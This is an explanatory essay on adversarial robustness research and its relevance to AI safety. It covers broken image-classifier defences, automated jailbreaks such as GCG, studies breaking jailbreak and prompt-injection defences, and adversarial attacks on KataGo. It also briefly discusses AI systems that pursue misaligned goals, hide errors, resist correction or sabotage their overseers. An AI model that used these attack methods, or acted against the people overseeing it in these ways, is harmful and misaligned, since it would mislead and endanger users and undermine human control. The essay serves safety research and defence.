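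This case has some merit. In 2017 OpenAI presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem, but its evidence was mostly fooled classifiers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped that a solution to the toy problem of small perturbations would also work on other problems. By 2018 the best solutions simply trained the model on the measure used to score it, and they did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack.

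Much of the claimed safety benefit depended on that hope. Developers can remove the mistakes they have found by training the model on them. If the improvement doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, the remaining mistakes are the ones developers don't know about, and they may now trust the model more than they should.

Dan H's own view was milder than his praise for the paper suggests. He described much of the small-perturbation research as work on a "simplified subproblem" that would lead to a more realistic one. He also said imperceptible changes make sense when people alter their own Facebook photographs to defeat face detection. Goodfellow defended the research as basic science that could reveal how deep networks work and might later help with security. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the 2019 paper on evaluation, argues similarly in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial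 Machine Learning*. He grants that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, as one well-known attack did, but thinks the attack points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models. This is a good reason to study the phenomenon, but a much weaker reason to think that hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers made a catastrophe less likely.

### A problem that industry would solve anyway

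In November 2020, after two years on a research agenda for AI existential safety, Andrew Critch scored ten research fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He defined existential safety as preventing harms from AI as bad as human extinction or worse, and called his scores entirely subjective. He rated out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. He saw no shortage of incentives to work on the problem, because companies need robust systems before they can sell AI products.

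Critch did not score adversarial robustness separately. His category, out-of-distribution robustness, covers every kind of distribution shift, whether or not anyone is attacking the system. His commercial argument is strongest where there is no attacker. A company whose speech system fails in noisy rooms will lose customers, but one whose system fails only under a clever attack may lose nothing until someone attacks it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that, as of 2023, people were mostly not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities. FAR.AI expected spending on the problem to grow enormously once a large part of the world economy depended on AI, which might be too late for anyone worried about the first very powerful systems.

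Commenting on Critch's post, Paul Christiano questioned its reasoning. He suspected Critch was assuming that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Under that assumption, robustness research brings the release forward but makes the released system no more reliable. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 4 to 6, the company can release the system with a speed of 4 instead of 6, so the public gets a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide.

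Critch gave the same 1 out of 10 to robustness and to preference learning, a central topic in alignment, so he was not singling out robustness. He wrote that contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful to existential safety. He thought the greater danger came from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and he gave 8 out of 10 to research on interpretability and on accountability. People who expect a catastrophe to come from a single misaligned system cannot rely on his score without explaining why they reject the view behind it.

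The commercial argument also came up in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from around 2020. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, expected the rest of the world to solve many robustness problems on its own. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter and was a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied that the same seemed true of alignment, since everyone wants AI systems that do what they are supposed to do.

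Shlegeris answered with an example about Uber. He gave nearly every driver five stars, although some were clearly better than others, and Uber didn't seem to try very hard to get more honest ratings. He feared that companies would likewise fix the simple alignment problems and live with the difficult ones, because something else would always be more urgent. His reasoning about alignment also applies to rare failures under attack, since companies can make their systems reliable in ordinary use without fixing the worst cases.

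FAR.AI agreed that adversarial robustness as a whole was not neglected, but found comparatively little work on highly capable, general systems facing realistic attackers. If the danger comes mainly from attacks on such systems, the number of papers on image classifiers is a poor guide to whether a new researcher would be useful.

### Waiting for better models

In March 2023, FAR.AI wrote that the safety community had "often assumed" robustness would come naturally with more capable AI systems. It named nobody, but Shah and Shlegeris had both said something close to that on the podcast. Shah predicted that adversarial examples for image classifiers would "mostly go away" as people trained bigger networks on more data. Shlegeris expected classifiers that could withstand small perturbations "in 5 or 10 years at the latest", through some mix of larger models, adversarial training and a few other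 clever ideas.

FAR.AI took seriously the possibility that adversarial attacks will stop working on truly intelligent systems. Many attacks exploit incompetence, and a model that understood pictures as well as a person does might be no easier to fool than a person. KataGo plays Go far better than any human but is known to have trouble with positions that require careful counting, so perhaps current systems only imitate intelligence.

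The reply in 2023 was that KataGo, despite its superhuman play, had lost to an adversary trained to beat it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had given a theoretical reason for doubt by showing that, on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model made fewer than one error per hundred million ordinary inputs. Neither Shlegeris's forecast nor Shah's looks good so far, since Rando and colleagues more recently judged the small-perturbation problem largely unsolved, but Shlegeris's longer deadline has not passed and Shah gave no date.

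FAR.AI also gave its own probabilities for whether adversarial robustness would be solved before or after transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

| Robustness is solved | FAR.AI's probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
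| Never | 35% |

FAR.AI thought a solution would probably come eventually. It considered a late solution more likely partly because AI systems might by then do much of the research, and because there would be far more money at stake. It compared the problem to cryptography, where attackers kept breaking new ciphers for decades until defenders developed some that have so far resisted attack. Someone who expects progress in AI to fix robustness therefore needs to say when, because a solution that arrives a few years after the first systems that could cause a catastrophe would not justify leaving the problem alone.

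### Mistakes and bad aims

A more fundamental objection is that being fooled is a failure of competence, whereas many alignment researchers expected a catastrophe to come from a competent system with the wrong aims. Shah said on the podcast that by alignment he usually meant "intent alignment", which requires an AI system to be trying to do what its user wants. Such a system may still make mistakes. Shlegeris, who credited the view to Christiano, put it more starkly: "it's not my problem if my AI system incompetently kills everyone". He meant that preventing such an accident was up to the people who make AI systems more capable, while his own job was to make sure the system was trying to cause good outcomes.

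Shah thought the small-perturbation setting was a slightly odd one for safety research because it did not really connect with how he expected an existential catastrophe to come about, which was through an AI system working against humans. A classifier that mislabels an altered picture of a panda gives no sign of working against anyone. Similarly, a medical AI system that someone tricks into misreading a scan may harm a patient, but it is still trying to diagnose people correctly, and it won't hide the error or resist when a doctor corrects it. A system with the wrong aims might do both, and greater ability would make it more dangerous.

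However, training also produces a system's aims, which may also fail on unusual inputs. Shah wanted whatever drives a system's "motivation" to be robust enough to agree with what people want in every situation likely to come up. Shlegeris divided robustness problems into two kinds. He considered the first kind, such as how to explore safely, a matter of capability and did not see it leading to an existential catastrophe. He worried about the second kind, in which a system trained to do well might acquire goals that matched its developers' goals in training but diverged from them elsewhere. He called this at least half of the AI safety problem. Finding the situations where the goals diverge requires searching for inputs that make the system fail, as adversarial robustness research does.

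Although Shlegeris said that incompetent catastrophes were not his problem, he thought that making image classifiers robust was a reasonable place to start. He doubted that success there would be enough to solve the harder problem, but if researchers could not manage it in about ten years, he would be "super pessimistic" about the rest. His view is close to OpenAI's 2017 argument for robustness work as practice. Christiano is also hard to class as a sceptic. He defended robustness research against Critch, saying that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. He wrote that making sure a system keeps a good property after training is basically the goal of out-of-distribution robustness research.

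A failure of competence in one system can also cause a failure of aims in another, so the two can't always be separated. FAR.AI conceded that a system with good aims "would not necessarily pose a danger" just because others could exploit it, especially if it could repair itself. It was more concerned about models that supervise the training of other models. When a supervising model makes mistakes, training can reward the wrong behavior and give the model being trained the wrong aims.

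The objection is strongest against worries about fooling the main system itself, but it isn't decisive there either. FAR.AI also considered a future in which robustness is never solved and a government tricks another country's powerful, well-meaning AI system into acting against its owners. The system's good aims would then offer little protection. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on how much power people have given the system, and the distinction between competence and aims doesn't determine that.

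### How many people dismissed it

Shah said he had "barely touched on" adversarial examples in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which linked to more than 300 articles. This is weak evidence that alignment researchers rejected adversarial robustness, because the main reason he gave was that he had not been following the field and couldn't summarise it well. He had also barely touched on interpretability, which alignment researchers clearly had not dismissed.

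In the review's short passage on the subject, Shah called the small-perturbation setting an interesting unsolved research problem but "in no way a realistic threat model", and observed that the field was already moving away from it. He thought it was asking too much to make AI systems robust to every possible mistake, since humans are not. He preferred to aim for an agent that always tries to do what people want, and he discussed a proposal to use adversarial training to find the situations in which an agent stops accepting human control. His newsletter listed adversarial examples as a topic within technical AI alignment.

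Other evidence that robustness research was dismissed comes from people who disagreed with the dismissal. FAR.AI's "often assumed" is an impression unsupported by any count. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a post from the jailbreak era, complains about discussions that end with "Meh, this doesn't seem solvable" and a remark that more capable models won't be fooled. Its author was paraphrasing, and people who argue for a neglected cause have reason to remember when others dismissed it.

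Robustness research also had plenty of support during the same years. CSET counted robustness among its three categories of AI safety. Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in 2021, when the subject was supposedly out of favour among people worried about catastrophe. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published that autumn, also supported the work.

Some of the apparent dismissal may have been a disagreement about labels. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) says that the two fields developed somewhat separately, and that Amodei and colleagues drew the line between them differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. Some people in security regard AI safety as a branch of security. A researcher who called adversarial examples "security" in 2019 might have meant that they were unimportant, or only that another field should work on them.

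No survey appears to have asked alignment researchers about adversarial robustness during these years, so the share who dismissed it is unknown. There is also no public record of funders turning down robustness projects because they thought the work irrelevant to catastrophe. The surviving evidence shows that several prominent people in alignment had little interest in small perturbations, and that at least two of them expected the problem to shrink. It does not show that most of the field thought worst-case failures were unimportant, and Shah, Shlegeris and Christiano all said such failures mattered.

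## Whether the early research carried over to language models

Most early research on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers, but by 2023 the AI systems that worried people most were language models. The older work could still help if its defences, attacks or testing methods applied to language models, or if people who had trained by doing it went on to study them. The defences have carried over least. The testing methods have been the most valuable, although people who built defences for language models were slow to use them.

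### Defences for image classifiers

For years, some researchers published defences for image classifiers and others broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, though none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the gradient by design. Some added a processing step that has no gradient, some altered each picture at random before classifying it, and some ran it through so many rounds of computation that the gradient became uselessly small or large.

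Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing gradients. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper. Four of the seven, tested alone, left models with 0% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, published by Mądry and his co-authors in 2017, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

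Researchers then began to test their defences more thoroughly. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past them all. Most of the defended models did no better than undefended ones under the new attacks. Twelve of the 13 teams that had built the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

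Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many papers claimed that combining their idea with adversarial training made a model more robust than either would alone, but several of these combinations turned out worse than adversarial training by itself.

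Adversarial training has kept improving. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest attack known against each. For most, that is AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. A model with ordinary training gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0% of attacked ones. Mądry's model gets 44.04% of attacked pictures right, and the leader as of April 2026, a 2024 model, gets 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object instead of 10, the best listed result is only 42.66%.

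Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They estimated that larger models and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack towards a ceiling of about 90%, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips. In a small study, people disagreed with the official label on about a tenth of the attacked pictures, because the alterations had changed what the pictures seemed to show. If about 90% is the right target, the best model was 46 points short of it in 2018 and is 16 points short now.

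The progress has come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured for 186 adversarially trained models. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, these models averaged 73% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same designs. Under attack they averaged 47%, even though the attacker could change each picture only half as much as on CIFAR-10. Few companies would accept that many extra mistakes in ordinary use unless they expected frequent attacks.

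Language-model developers could not simply adopt adversarial training in this form, because it needs a clear limit on what the attacker may change and a quick way to search for the worst change within that limit. Rando and colleagues point out that language models have neither, so developers train them on attacks that have already succeeded. Mathematical proofs of robustness have not helped much either. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most such methods required too much computation even for large image datasets, and language models are far bigger than the classifiers those methods were built for.

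Latent adversarial training is the closest descendant of the image defences. It searches for damaging changes to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than for damaging text. Activations can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so the search becomes easy again. But the method also has the same weakness as the image defences. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the technical safety research it wanted to fund, explains that current versions search only within a distance ε of activations they have already seen. The inputs that cause rare and very bad behaviour may produce activations much further away.

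### Automated attacks on text

An attack on an image classifier uses the gradient to adjust every pixel slightly. An attack on text has to replace whole tokens, which are words or parts of words, because a token can't be adjusted slightly. The gradient can still suggest which replacements might help, but a program has to test them. Researchers had adapted this kind of search to text classifiers by 2017, and in 2023 two papers applied similar ideas to aligned language models, which developers train to be helpful and harmless.

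*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), by Carlini, Tramèr and others, asked whether aligned models stay harmless when someone optimises an input against them. Some alignment researchers believe that sufficiently advanced language models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk. The paper argued that, if they are right, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating, and alignment techniques that ignore optimised inputs are unlikely to remove the danger. Goodfellow had made much the same argument in 2017, before aligned language models existed. But a jailbroken chatbot that answers one forbidden question does far less harm than an advanced system that acts against its owners, so the argument also depends on how much a model can do after a single failure.

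*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced an automated jailbreak called GCG, which other researchers have used widely. The terms "universal" and "transferable" both come from research on images. Transfer is especially useful against language models because companies keep the parameters of many leading models secret, and an attacker can search for a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on a secret one.

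These automated attacks were weaker than those on image classifiers. A standard attack with full access to the model could completely defeat an undefended image classifier of almost any size. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models typically succeeded much less than 100% of the time, even against models with no extra defence. Other researchers got close to 100% in 2024, but only by combining automated search with jailbreaks written by people. The automated methods mostly produced gibberish, while people used role-play, persuasion and long conversations. Those tactics often work better, but they are hard to express as a quantity that a program can maximise.

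Automated attacks were also slow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives GCG's standard setting as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes ten search steps per picture, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that even this makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. The comparison is rough, because an attack used in training can be less thorough than a real one, but it helps explain why developers could not copy the defence that had worked for images.

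Language-model researchers got the idea of an automated jailbreak, and some of the first tools for finding one, from image research. But the strongest attacks came from people experimenting by hand, who didn't need to know anything about gradients.

### Testing a defence against someone who has studied it

A defender has to show that no jailbreak works, but testing a defence against a fixed list of known jailbreaks shows only whether it stops those on the list. Suppose a filter stops 99% of them, and each new rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 300 rewordings has a 95% chance that at least one works. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from their failures and target the defence's particular weaknesses.

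By 2020, most people who proposed defences for image classifiers at least tried to follow this reasoning, but many who proposed defences for language models did not. Nasr and colleagues found that they usually tested their defences against old collections of jailbreaks, or ran general-purpose attacks such as GCG without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues judged this "strictly *worse*" than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

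Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They used gradient methods, a language model that learned to write attacks by trial and error, an evolutionary search, and human attackers. For each defence they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

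| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
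| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether untrusted text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows exactly how it works, but an attack that took no account of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

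Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. On a smaller set of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time. The combined efforts of hundreds of people are a demanding standard for one program, but the result is still the opposite of what happened with images, where algorithms that needed little computation found attacks far better than any person could.

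Some of these failures were predictable from research on image classifiers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train a model on attacks prepared in advance. The image research had shown that this gives little protection against new attacks, and that a defender has to keep searching for new attacks during training. Carlini and Wagner had also shown in 2017 that an attacker can fool an image classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time, and the filters failed in a similar way.

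The success rates do not measure how hard it would be to attack a real system. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. When they attacked the filters, they also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company might hide. They still recommended filters as one part of a larger defence, because a filter can stop unskilled attackers.

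Schwinn and colleagues warned in February 2025 that research on language models risked repeating the cycle of flawed defences. They also thought that the old testing rules would not be enough. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit can always succeed by replacing it with another, so if a defence appears to survive, the test must be flawed. But automated attacks on language models can fail even without limits, so a failed attack may mean either that the defence is good or that the search for an attack was poor.

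Deciding what counts as success is also difficult. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that this judge can make mistakes or be fooled, and that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe. Companies often update their models without saying so, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

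Schwinn and colleagues propose studying one type of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download, with shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues likewise want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on narrow, formally defined problems like the earlier small-perturbation setting. Gilmer and his co-authors complained in 2018 that this setting resembled no real attack. But its clear rules let Tramèr and others prove particular claims wrong, and they make the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 meaningful.

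Rando and colleagues consider the more hopeful view that progress only looks slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that this improves average behaviour and has "barely improved" the worst case. The 12 broken defences support their argument, since several had looked almost perfect against familiar attacks. But the study of those defences also suggests that useful tests do not always need a formal definition of harm. In a prompt injection test, a researcher can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file.

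### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

Many of the people who exposed weak defences for image models later did the same for language models. Nicholas Carlini helped break the ICLR defences in 2018 while at Berkeley, and had moved to Google by 2020 and to Anthropic by 2025. Florian Tramèr led the 2020 study at Stanford and now works at ETH Zurich, where he has helped build tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Both were among the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, alongside researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

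David Wagner, the third author of the 2018 paper, later worked on defences including StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and then helped lead the study that broke it. Five of the eight people who created RobustBench also helped create JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark for language models.

These examples show that experience with images helped some of the leading researchers on jailbreaks, but nobody appears to have counted how many image researchers moved to language models. Adaptive testing spread slowly, which suggests that the knowledge stayed within a fairly small group. If most people designing language-model defences had come from image robustness, they would probably not have needed a reminder about adaptive testing in 2025.

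Safety funders have followed the subject to language models. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. The funder, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, put adversarial machine learning first among five groups of topics. It also marked eight topics as favourites, and four of them were in that group:

- inputs that make language-model agents competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid
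- tests of whether AI systems could sabotage the people overseeing them
- deliberately corrupted models on which to try out safety methods
- alternatives to adversarial training.

None of the 21 areas was about image classifiers. Open Philanthropy justified the adversarial group by arguing that an AI system needs this kind of testing before anyone can trust that it is unlikely to fail catastrophically. It cautioned that the list reflected what its staff knew best and was not a ranking of the most important research.

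In its detailed guide, Open Philanthropy also took a position in the old argument about security, saying it was more interested in safety (violations that happen when nobody is trying to cause them) than in security (violations that an adversary causes). It excluded mistakes and misunderstandings from its jailbreak topic because it expected those to decline as models became more capable. It wanted alternatives to standard adversarial training because that method "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" when applied to language models. So the funder kept the search for worst-case failures but accepted much of the criticism of the rest of the field.

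### Whether safety funding made a difference

Several recipients of the early robustness grants later did work that mattered for language models. Open Philanthropy supported Tramèr while he was a student. Wagner and Ludwig Schmidt also had grants, and Schmidt co-wrote *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* A funder would hope to see careers like these, but it is unclear what the recipients would have done without the money.

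Most of the work would probably have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in 2021, after the two big studies of broken image defences. Wagner had co-written the first, and two other grant recipients, Mądry and Wieland Brendel, had co-written the second, so Open Philanthropy was often funding people already committed to the subject. Carlini co-wrote both studies and did not receive one of those grants. The field was also large, with 98 defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking alone. Once jailbreaks and prompt injections threatened commercial products, AI companies had their own reasons to hire people who understood these attacks.

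Open Philanthropy's funding may have affected what people studied more than how many people studied it. Tramèr is the most plausible case of the funding making a difference, since a small gift can matter a lot to a student and his later work has been unusually influential. But Open Philanthropy already thought highly of him, and other funders might have too. A better test would compare the researchers it funded with similar ones it turned down, but no such comparison appears to exist.

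The 2025 call was more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. Companies want to stop customers from jailbreaking their products, and they increasingly use filters and monitors around the model to do it. In its request for alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy excluded these defenses and asked for methods that make a single model reliable by itself. It reasoned that monitors have defects too, and that people or AI systems might learn to evade them. A company whose filters work well enough for its customers has less reason to fund that research.

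## Whether more capable systems become robust on their own

Prominent people in AI safety disagreed about whether general progress in AI would improve robustness. Shah and Shlegeris had both expected image classifiers' lack of robustness to fade, and Shah thought bigger networks and more data would be enough. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that adversarial robustness "is barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning general improvements in what AI systems can do.

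Which forecast looks right depends partly on what counts as robust. Absolute robustness is measured by how often a system fails under a stated attack. Relative robustness compares the resources an attacker needs to make the system fail with those the defender uses to prevent it. A system that can be broken in principle can still be safe in practice. For example, anyone could break a modern cipher by trying every possible key, but the search would take far too long.

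Shah and Shlegeris were forecasting absolute robustness to small changes in images. Hendrycks and Woodside mostly were too, but they also made a claim about the defender's costs, that robustness had no "economically feasible scaling laws". FAR.AI's 2023 probabilities are about relative cost, because its definition of "solved" requires only that there be no practical way to cause a catastrophe.

In 2023 the evidence from image classifiers was mixed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that pre-training, a first round of training on a large general dataset, makes classifiers more robust. But defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and if they continue to, the most capable system at any given time will probably be poorly defended.

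### Beating a superhuman Go program

Perhaps classifiers fail under attack only because they aren't good enough yet. If so, a system that is far better than people at its task should resist attack. Gleave's early experiments could not test this. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described attacks on simulated robots that take penalty kicks and wrestle. One adversarial goalkeeper beat the kicker by falling over and wriggling on the ground, without trying to block the ball. It had trained for at most 20 million steps, while the robots it attacked had trained for at least 500 million. When Gleave's team hid the goalkeeper from the kicker, the kicker did well again.

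These robots were not especially good at football, though. Gleave suspected he could also beat a neural network that played Go better than people, but thought it would be much harder if the program searched several moves ahead.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but could not see the network's parameters. Because the adversary started from random play, the researchers first matched it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

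The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this by restricting when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

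KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary, which had used about 14% as much computation in training as KataGo had. At 10 million positions, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it had not learned to play Go well. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy by studying its games. Playing without computer help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

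Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin, while the language models of the time were still worse than people at many tasks. Because Go is a contest, KataGo had also trained against an opponent trying to beat it. The adversary could only place a stone or pass, and KataGo's search could catch some of its network's mistakes.

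They conceded that Go programs might still be unusually vulnerable. A program that learns by playing copies of itself may rarely see the positions that a different kind of opponent would create. The result refutes the idea that superhuman skill at a task is enough to make a system robust at it. A system with more general abilities might do better, but results from Go can't show whether it would.

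### Attempts to defend KataGo

People can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring attack, but KataGo's developer only partly succeeded in teaching the superhuman program to do so. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Later versions almost always beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a version with this defense, it won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

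Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked newer versions that had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two other defences. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained that adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The second was a different type of neural network. KataGo misjudges large groups, and its developer had suggested that this might be because its convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions.

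The table gives the results, including those of Wang and colleagues for the undefended program.

| Go program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, undefended (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
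| KataGo trained on attack positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone gift was a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Training that adversary took only 6% as much computation as training the KataGo version it beat. The figure was less than 5% for the separately trained adversary in the table and 26% for the last adversary of the nine rounds.

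None of the three defences made KataGo robust in the absolute sense. The variations on the ring attack look minor to a person, but after learning to stop one, KataGo could not reliably stop the next.

The results are less discouraging when attack and defense are compared by the computation each takes. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and more training didn't help it. Wang and colleagues had also found that each extra percentage point of wins took more computation against a defended network than against an undefended one. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. The main obstacle was finding attacks to train on. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A way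 to find varied attacks with less computation would therefore help the defender a lot, though real attackers could use it too.

### What size buys a language model

People now worry about language models rather than narrow systems like Go programs. FAR.AI tested whether language models become more robust as they grow. Its first report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (July 2024), found that larger models tended to be harder to attack, but that the effect was weak and noisy. Chance differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger.

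Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extended the work to models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide whether it is harmful. The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the end of a text, and an attack succeeded only if it made the model misclassify a text it had originally classified correctly.

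For Pythia, a family of open models built for research, the benefit of size depended on the task. The attack fooled the smallest model on almost all film reviews, but the largest on less than 20%. On the task of judging which of two words was longer, size made no difference. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that attack success on spam had fallen from around 90% to 10%, but that this took about a thousandfold increase in model size. Within that range, one fifty-fold increase made the spam detector easier to fool.

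In one of their tests, Howe and colleagues asked chat models from the Qwen2.5 family harmful questions, and each larger model resisted attack better than the next smaller one. But these models, unlike the classifiers, had received safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from it.

Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the string from the very end of the text to near the end, but no model resisted it reliably when the string came at the beginning.

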